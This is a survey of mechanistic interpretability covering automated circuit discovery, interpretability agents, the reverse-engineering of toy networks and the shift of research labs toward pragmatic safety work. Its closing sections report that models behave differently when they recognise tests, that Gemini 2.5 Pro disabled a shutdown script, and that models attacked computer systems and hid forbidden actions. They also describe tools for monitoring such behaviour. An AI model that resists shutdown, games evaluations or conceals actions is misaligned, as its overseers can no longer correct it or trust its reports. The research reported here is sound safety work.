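Software can draw an attribution graph automatically, but people still group its features, interpret the groups and choose which ones to test. The division of work is similar for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. Programs can now do most of the localisation, which took the Redwood team many rounds of path patching. Explaining the components and designing good tests are harder to automate, and language-model agents have only recently become capable enough to try.

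### Searching for the circuit

An automated search selects which edges to keep in a graph of the model. In GPT-2 small, the nodes are the 144 attention heads, the 12 MLPs, the input and the logits. Each edge carries one node's output to a later node. A head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, so there are about 32,000 edges. A person still chooses the behaviour, the pairs of prompts and the metric.

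ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries the edges one at a time, starting from the logits:

1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the altered prompt.
2. Run the model and measure how far its output moves.
3. If the output moves by less than a threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.

ACDC tests each edge in a model that already lacks the edges it removed earlier. If two edges do the same job, it therefore removes the first one it reaches and keeps the second, so the circuit depends partly on the search order. ACDC is also slow. When Khadka ran it on ten behaviours, each required between 3,400 and 20,000 runs of the model.

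Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is

effect ≈ (u's output on the altered prompt − u's output on the original) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input)

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as v's input changes, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give the estimates for all 32,000 edges. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

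The estimate goes wrong when the metric doesn't change at a steady rate. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the altered one, and the metric equals that number up to 2 and then stays flat. Swapping 3 for 1 lowers the metric from 2 to 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several inputs that blend the two prompts. The gradient is 0 for half of the way from 3 to 1 and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. The estimates are much rougher in real models. Khadka cites the original analysis of EAP-IG, which found only a weak correlation between an edge's score and its true effect. Both versions also score edges one at a time, so they can miss backups, which JuntaLearner's search over groups of heads is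 meant to catch.

In 2025 Mueller and colleagues released MIB, a benchmark for comparing localisation methods. Khan and colleagues note that it reports two scores based on faithfulness. Both combine results from circuits of many sizes, because a method's performance can vary with size. One rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the other rewards circuits whose performance is close to the full model's, neither weaker nor stronger. In the first results, attribution methods such as EAP-IG and methods that use gradient descent to learn which edges to mask did best.

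### A search that carries over to new behaviours

All of these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. With MechRL, Khadka tried to train a search procedure once and reuse it. MechRL uses reinforcement learning to train a policy, a small network that takes the graph as input and selects which edges to cut next. The policy is rewarded for removing edges and penalised if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka trained it on four variants each of the Mary-and-John, greater-than and docstring tasks, then tested it on seven other behaviours.

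Without further training, the policy's circuits for six of the new behaviours contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named. This overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit with hundreds of edges can include a large share of GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs. Better evidence is that random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of zero. Further training on each new behaviour improved the circuits, which were smaller than those of a policy trained from scratch for more than twice as long.

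The table compares the three methods on six behaviours. The policy had trained on the first three and had brief extra training on the other three.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 211 edges | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Docstring | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (faithfulness 0.89) |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | Missed the target with 3,000 | 290 |
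| Capital of a country | Missed the target (best 0.72) | Missed the target with 3,000 | 650 (faithfulness 0.89) |

The target was a faithfulness of 0.9, where 1 means that the circuit's output probabilities match the model's and 0 means that they are no closer to the model's than when every edge is cut. ACDC usually found the smallest circuits. EAP-IG needed far less computation and did nearly as well on behaviours that depend on a few strong edges, but it did poorly on the others.

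The learned policy saves no labour yet. It needs about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, against an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took around 600,000. It would have to search roughly a hundred behaviours before the runs it saved matched those used in training, and the extra training on a new behaviour takes another 40,000 runs each time. The policy also chooses only among 3,000 edges that EAP-IG has already selected. Khadka had to exclude induction because a faithful induction circuit in GPT-2 small required a pool of about 16,000 edges.

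### Circuits with known answers

None of these programs explains what a component does. Khan and colleagues assigned that task to language-model agents in June 2026, using circuits that people had already located. Grading the agents required circuits whose workings were known for certain.

Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer, but the compiled weights look nothing like trained ones. InterpBench is a collection of more realistic transformers, each trained to match a compiled one under interchange interventions, so that swapping a component's activations has the effect the program predicts. The training also penalises any influence from components outside the circuit. The resulting weights resemble those of an ordinary trained model, but each component in the circuit still corresponds to a known variable in the program.

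Khan and colleagues used 84 of these networks, which perform tasks such as counting, sorting or matching tokens. They described each of the 163 components and gave it one of five tags, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property. The circuits are tiny, with two components on average and ten at most.

The agents work within a system called HYVE. It gives them the circuit and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and they take one component at a time:

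1. Observe: write and run code to inspect the component's attention or activations, and summarise the results.
2. Hypothesise: propose what the component does.
3. Validate: plan an intervention, state which result would refute the hypothesis, run it and give a verdict.

If the result refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, making at most three attempts in total. At the end it tags each component and describes the task. Two of the four models tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each graded all the descriptions, including their own. The lower of the two grades counted.

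| Model | Correct tags | Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The component descriptions matter most, and the three stronger models score lowest on them. Tags are easier to get right, since answering "mapper" every time would score 44%. An agent can also work out the task from the examples alone. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, it described as many tasks correctly as HYVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

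### Where the agents fail

The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had trouble testing them. One network, like the Tracr model described earlier, calculates the running proportion of x's. Its first MLP marks each x, and an attention head then averages the marks over all earlier positions. One agent wrote that the head attends mainly to the x's, which is wrong. It planned to test this by ablating the head and seeing whether the output changed with the proportion of x's. This test can show whether the head is needed, but not what it computes, because both accounts of its attention predict the same result.

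Human raters gave GPT-5.4's test plans the highest average score, 1.71 out of 2, against 1.41 for Gemini's and 1.24 for Claude's. These scores are rough, because the raters agreed with each other only moderately. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's code failed, often because of mismatched array sizes or wrong token positions. Claude's code almost always ran, but it often tested too little.

Skipping validation lowered the share of correct task descriptions from 83% to 69% for Gemini, from 75% to 65% for Claude and from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4. The quality of the component descriptions fell by at most 0.07. The agents' first guesses therefore already contained much of what they got right, but without a test those guesses are only plausible explanations.

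Running the whole benchmark cost $148 with Claude ($1.76 per circuit) and $34 with Gemini ($0.40 per circuit), though there are no published figures for human hours for comparison. At these prices, researchers could test explanations far more thoroughly than anyone does by hand. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recommends running experiments on neurons and circuits "at agentic scale".

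### A circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a naturally trained model, using ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or seems to use, when it adds three numbers. They deliberately included four that look important but have little causal effect. Human raters compared the agents' descriptions with roles that the team had worked out through its own experiments:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
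|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude used the loop to find that head 16.1 is a backup for two other heads. Head 16.1 attends to the third number, so Claude first proposed that it was the main head carrying that number to the end of the prompt. Ablating it had no effect, and Claude rejected the idea. Claude then proposed that it backs up heads 15.3 and 15.31, and ablated all three together. Accuracy fell further than it did with only 15.3 and 15.31 ablated. Single ablations miss this kind of redundancy, and Claude found it by following up a failed prediction.

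Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark but did worst here. It often assumed that a component caused the answer just because the component's output pointed toward the right number. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the reversal suggests that success on tiny compiled circuits does not reliably predict success on real ones.

### Answers from memory

An agent graded on whether it rediscovers a published circuit may have been trained on the paper describing that circuit. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits. Its explanations agreed with the human ones often enough to look competitive. The team then asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run anything. It correctly listed the name movers, S-inhibition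 heads, induction heads and previous-token heads by layer and number, but added two wrong heads to the duplicate-token class. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, could also recall the circuit.

Nothing in the agent's ordinary work showed that it remembered the paper. It never mentioned recognising the task, and it mostly avoided the paper's terms. Its score was also imperfect, so an imperfect score doesn't rule out memory.

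Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing the results with a scrambled copy before the agent saw them. Performance hardly changed until the scrambled copy made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. The fall shows that the agent was using the evidence to some extent. Its steady performance below 70% could mean either that it could still interpret the noisy results or that it filled the gaps from memory.

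Guessing is a related problem. Claude showed no sign of remembering the circuit for tracking which object is in which box, but it could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone. An agent that ran its own experiments scored about the same as Claude did when given a fixed set of results in a single request.

The published answers can be wrong too. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but across 150 ordinary passages it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On the Mary-and-John circuit, the human grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random ones averaged −0.28. The measure does not test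 whether the description of the heads' job is right.

Khan and colleagues left the Mary-and-John circuits out of their benchmark for this reason. They chose the Llama circuit partly because its paper appeared after the three models' reported training cutoffs.

### What newer models can do

The models in HYVE date from early 2026 or earlier, and agents have improved quickly since. The newer results mostly concern single features or whole small networks, so they don't directly show how much better agents have become at explaining circuits.

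Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, asked ten agents, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find the one feature, out of 131,072 in a layer of Gemma 2 9B, that best represents a concept such as Portuguese text. The first test measured how well the chosen feature separates relevant text from similar but irrelevant text. The best agent on this test scored 92.9 out of 100, and features chosen by experts scored 98.9. The second test measured how strongly the feature pushes the model's writing toward the concept. The best agent on this test scored 31.5, and the experts' features scored 57.8. Some of the experts' features came from a public list of features known to steer the model, which gave them an advantage on the second test. Even so, the agents were again better at finding features that accompany a concept than features that produce it.

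In an earlier system, agents tested their explanations of features and then revised them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that a revised explanation ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model. But each original explanation competed with up to four revisions. With four, a revision would rank first 80% of the time even if all five explanations were equally good, so these figures are little evidence that revising helps.

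In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (November 2026) skipped the usual tools, giving GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks and asking what the networks do. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the core of the study with Claude Opus 5.5, adding controls and fixing the grading rules in advance. Both studies included three small language models that work one character at a time, and showed the AI only their middle layers. Astra listed exactly the heads that copy earlier characters in all three. Claude's answers included the measured copying head in all 15 runs. Neither AI was told where to look, so these results combine localisation with a simple explanation.

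Claude did worse when the weights held no pattern it could recognise. When asked which language the three networks had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, though one had been trained on Python code and another on romanised Japanese. Kundu concludes that Claude reads familiar structures, such as attention circuits, and otherwise guesses the most likely answer.

Both models also repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to repeat itself in long reasoning until it runs out of space. Astra traced the loops to a single direction that two MLPs write to the residual stream. It removed that direction by editing 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude instead made the choice of the next token more random and adjusted the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the reasoning, leaving the internal direction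 unchanged. Its edits raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. Since such different edits can fix the same fault, a successful repair is weak evidence that the AI has correctly identified the cause.

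## Has any neural network been reverse-engineered completely?

Researchers have come closest to complete reverse-engineering with tiny networks that do a single mathematical task. Such a task has an exact definition, and researchers can check every possible input if the network is small enough. Several teams that reported a complete explanation still missed something. By one of the strictest standards in use, the largest network that anyone "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters.

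### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reported that they had fully reverse-engineered how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. The network, which has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 is 7. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those first and learned to answer the rest only much later, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

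The network places each number on several clock-like circles and adds by turning, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J does. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the sine and cosine of the total angle, for example cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
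3. The output weights compare the total with every possible answer c, using cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).
4. The network adds up the results from all the circles to get the logit of c.

The cosine in the third step reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On a single circle, the nearest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, so the right answer would score only slightly higher. The network therefore uses five circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that a wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually further away on another.

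The evidence came from the weights as well as from ablation. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies, capture nearly all of the matrix that maps neurons to logits. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies seriously harmed performance, while removing all the others reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the part of the network the formula leaves out was making the predictions worse.

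One step remained unexplained. The MLP's neurons can only set negative values to zero, and the team did not show how they produce the products in the second step. It fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs rather than deriving those outputs from the weights.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In networks with ordinary attention, they found the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that every head weighted both numbers equally, the network learned another method, the Pizza.

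The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4, and all three midpoints lie on the line that joins 2 and 8. The network can therefore read the sum from the line that the midpoint is on. The two algorithms give different logits:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks to zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. For example, on a circle of 12 numbers, 5 + 11 is 4 and 1 + 7 is 8, but both midpoints are at the centre, so the network can't distinguish the two sums. Using several circles makes up for this. The network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

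The method a network learns seems to depend on which operations it can perform easily. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which MLP neurons can compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues varied the attention gradually from fixed to fully learned, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched closer to the fully learned end. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for future study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for what the different circuits have in common.

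The Pizza account had a gap of its own. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the MLP does in such a network, which has to turn the direction of the midpoint, (a+b)/2, into a+b. Each neuron responds most strongly at its own angle, and the angle at which it writes its output is double that. Added together, the neurons approximate an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve:

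∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

Here ReLU sets negative values to zero, k includes the factor 2π/59, and φ runs around the whole circle. The network's sum came within 3% to 5% of the exact integral.

Yip and colleagues also noticed that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in this network's logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though the network was supposed to be using the Pizza. The Clock formula fits better because the neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which helps most for the pairs that the Pizza handles badly. Zhong and colleagues had seen the extra circles this signal produces but thought they mattered little to the final answers.

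Sometimes a network looks uninterpretable only because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Modular multiplication seemed to require a messy mixture of every frequency until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) switched to a transform suited to multiplication and found that the network multiplies by adding exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5.

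### Two explanations of the same network

Another dispute concerned networks that combine shuffles. Five items can be shuffled into 120 orders, and one shuffle followed by another always amounts to a single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that matches them. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task and architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They said they had "completely" reverse-engineered the network, and they found almost no sign of matrix multiplication.

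In their account, neurons check facts such as whether item 1 ends up in position 5. This happens only if the first shuffle puts item 1 in the place from which the second shuffle fills position 5. To test this, a neuron gives each place a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. It takes the number for the place where the first shuffle puts item 1 and subtracts the number for the place the second shuffle draws from. If the result is zero, item 1 ends up in position 5. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any ordering.

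Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, but reversing only one reduced it to 0%. The neurons normally set negative sums to zero. Letting them output the absolute value instead improved the networks, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

These results are less persuasive than they look. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew Stander and colleagues' account could not be right, and the results went in the same direction. They concluded that both earlier teams had found real properties of individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The matrices do matter, because they rearrange a small set of vectors, such as the corners of a tetrahedron in the version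 with four items. Each neuron's input weights give the positions of those vectors along one direction, which explains both sets of observations.

The evidence in these disputes was mostly sound, but a good fit was wrongly taken as a sign that nothing important was missing. That inference is especially risky when many explanations can fit the same network, as with the tiny XOR networks. Researchers needed a way to measure what an explanation leaves out.

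### Proofs as a test of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a way to measure how well a network is understood. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The proof computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights, using worst-case assumptions for anything the explanation doesn't cover. A good explanation makes the proof much shorter while keeping the guarantee close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this measure favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

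The team tried the idea on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. In their simple explanation, a single attention head gives each integer roughly 3.4 times as much attention as the integer one below it, then copies what it attends to.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each exhaustively | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
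| Also use the explanation to group similar inputs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Some proofs that further simplified the attention weights guaranteed less than a third. The main obstacle is noise, the small differences between each weight matrix and its simplified description. These differences add up to little in practice, but Gross and colleagues could not explain why, so the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination.

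Wu and colleagues applied the same test to the shuffling dispute, using 100 networks. Proofs based on the account of Stander and colleagues guaranteed 0% for every network. Proofs based on the combined account took a third of the time needed to try every input and guaranteed 50.4% on average, with nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the others. When these proofs failed, the team examined the networks involved and found that many departed from the combined account. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

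However, a low guarantee doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof may be clumsy. Wu and colleagues accept that the explanation that scored 0% contains real insights. Yip and colleagues could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the error in their integral, depending on the frequency, although the true error was 3% to 5%.

### Mechanistic estimates and surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the first work on compact proofs, now uses a standard without the guarantee. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. It has spent the most time on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

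For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is deduced from the weights rather than measured by running the network on examples. Unlike a proof, the estimate can be slightly wrong, so it doesn't have to assume the worst about noise. Guessing 10% accuracy for a network that chooses among ten positions would count as a mechanistic estimate, but a very poor one.

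ARC judges estimates in two ways. The practical test is whether an estimate comes as close to the true accuracy as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The stricter test, surprise accounting, measures in bits the coincidences that the explanation leaves unexplained. A fact with an even chance of being true adds 1 bit, and one with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11.

total surprise = surprise in the facts the explanation relies on + surprise that remains about the accuracy

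The Alignment Research Center (ARC) measures an explanation of a network by its total surprise, in bits. This is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour given the explanation. ARC counts the network as fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The idea is that training can account for only a limited number of coincidences, so an explanation that relies on more has probably missed a reason why some of them occur together.

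### Ten parameters

These networks read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons:

new state = ReLU(state weights × old state + input weights × new number)

logits = output weights × final state

The smallest network reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has two hidden neurons, with two input weights, four state weights and four output weights. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one.

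ARC's analysis led to a version with hand-picked weights, all +1 or −1, that never makes a mistake. After reading x₀, its neurons hold x₀ and −x₀, with the negative one set to zero. After x₁, they hold x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, again with the negative one set to zero. The logits for the first and second positions are then x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. Given 3 and then 5, the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

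The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are less tidy. If x₀ and x₁ are the axes of a graph, the graph divides into six wedges, and within each wedge the second logit minus the first is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

with both coefficients positive. In four of the wedges, the network is always right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes, so there the coefficients need to be equal. They match to about one part in 2,048. This slight mismatch tilts the line at which the network switches its answer, and the network is wrong only for pairs that fall between the tilted line and the true one. Their share is

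1 ÷ (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well. The surprise adds up as follows:

| Fact | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each state weight is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| The near-equal coefficients in two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
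| What remains surprising about the accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to push the coefficients together. This judgement is not a measurement, but it is a reasonable basis for calling the network fully understood.

### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

The next network takes three numbers as input, has four hidden neurons and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking wedges one by one would soon become impractical, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of inputs. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights, so that one check could cover several regions. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands this network fully, but is less sure than it is for the smaller one.

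The network that resisted has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out five of the neurons, which depend almost entirely on one another:

| Neuron | Approximate value at each step |
|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number so far, leaving out the latest |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds neuron 2's value, or zero if it doesn't |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest |
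| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but leaving out the second-latest number when finding the largest |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but leaving out the third-latest number when finding the largest |

This task is easier if you find the maximum of the list with each number left out in turn. For the list 3, 9, 7, this gives 9, 7 and 9. The result that differs, 7, is the second-largest number, and its position in the results matches the position of the largest number in the list. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time.

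The hand-built network shows that the method works, but not that the trained network uses it. It needs 22 hidden neurons, six more than the trained network has, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to anything in the hand-built one. The other 11 trained neurons are mostly too densely connected to separate into small groups. The descriptions in the table are approximate, with larger errors for more complex neurons. Above all, the hand-built network provides no way to deduce that the trained one is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90% or 99%.

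ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. The bar is high. The typical error of an estimate from n random lists is

√(0.953 × 0.047 ÷ n)

or about 0.2 percentage points for 10,000 lists. To prevent lucky guesses, ARC suggests averaging the error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

Readers who took up the challenge have made some progress. One found that four of the neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network makes no mistakes if every input except the two largest is set to zero, which suggests that the other eight numbers cause its errors. The same reader found that the hidden state moves along a spiral, and that the output weights convert its angle into a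 position. These accounts still rely heavily on patterns seen while running the network, and neither reader has reported an estimate deduced from the weights. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on 31 August 2026, Hilton (2026) still said that beating sampling can be surprisingly hard, so the challenge was probably still open then.

### Do the difficulties carry over to language models?

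ARC argues that researchers will probably not fully understand networks with billions of parameters until networks with a few hundred are easy to understand. It adds that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so a complete account of a language model would have to explain how it does them.

The second argument is right about what a complete account must cover, but a language model might do the task in a way that is easier to explain. The 432-parameter network has to store all its information about the list in 16 numbers, which may be why its neurons are so entangled. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied can access the whole list, and their method for finding the largest number can be described in one sentence. Some researchers train transformers with mostly zero weights to keep the parts separate. In other respects, AlgZoo's networks are easier to explain because,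 unlike language models, they have one task, a precise definition of a right answer and a known distribution of inputs.

A more basic objection is that ARC's standard is stricter than useful understanding requires. An engineer could correctly predict what happens when neuron 2 is ablated without being able to deduce the network's accuracy to a fraction of a percentage point, and sampling already provides that figure with little computation. An estimate could also meet the standard without helping anyone understand the network. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

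The case for the standard is stronger for behaviour too rare for sampling to find. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. An explanation of only the model's usual behaviour will probably miss it too, because the cause may lie in what the explanation leaves out. ARC wants to estimate the probability of such rare events, and considers partial success useful even without full understanding.

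## Is complete reverse engineering still being pursued, and by what routes?

Complete explanations of neural networks are rare partly because few researchers now work towards them. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once aimed mainly to reverse-engineer language models, but both have since turned to safety problems that a partial understanding can help solve. ARC, the company Goodfire and some researchers at OpenAI still pursue deeper explanations. Some of them are trying to make the task easier, either by training models that are simpler to understand or by studying individual neurons again.

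### Why Google DeepMind and Anthropic changed course

Google DeepMind's team explained its decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team was disappointed by progress towards complete explanations, both its own and the wider field's. It listed several obstacles, including components that compensate when others are ablated and sparse autoencoders whose errors show "no signs of going away". Newer models add to the difficulty because they write long chains of reasoning, choose each token partly at random and use software tools, so an explanation of one token covers very little of what they do.

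Models had also begun to behave in ways that safety researchers wanted to study directly. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, it found none, because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers recorded the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction, although the field had put far more effort into them. Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that ambitious reverse engineering had been useless for this result.

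The team still works with the insides of models, using methods such as steering them by adding or subtracting vectors and training probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations. But it tries the easiest method first, which often doesn't involve activations. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

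These priorities affect which circuits researchers study. Google DeepMind aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working. Researchers have come closest to complete explanations in toy models and GPT-2 small, but Google DeepMind holds projects on these models to a higher standard because the findings may not carry over to current models.

The team doesn't think ambitious work should stop, but it thinks most additional researchers would achieve more elsewhere. It tentatively thinks that networks contain some prominent, readable structure and a long tail of messy heuristics, and that nearly all the field's successes concern the readable part. The in-context learning circuit fits this description, since hundreds of its unnamed heads had almost no effect individually but mattered together.

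Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proven difficult, but urgency was also a major reason for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may catch fewer faults. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

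The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise. One of its newer tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), translates activations into text. The method trains two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so.

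Such a description may show what a model represents at one point, but not how earlier layers computed it or how later ones use it. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the harsher criticism that the describing model can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. The post also argues that judging interpretability by performance on practical tasks will drive out work that mainly produces understanding.

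### The case for complete understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI argued the opposite in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking personally and not for OpenAI's team. Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each value gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that it helps to know why a fix works, because future models will probably differ greatly from current ones and a fix that isn't understood may stop working without warning.

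Google DeepMind worries that research without practical tests can drift. Gao replies that ambitious work can be measured too, for instance by replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from an explanation, or by causal scrubbing. On the strongest such measures, every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero". Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve and hasn't run out of ways to measure progress. The result also supports Google DeepMind's view of how far away the goal is, since these measures can't yet show which approach is better. Researchers have to use weaker measures in the meantime, and Gao admits they have little incentive to adopt stricter ones, which make new results look no better than old ones.

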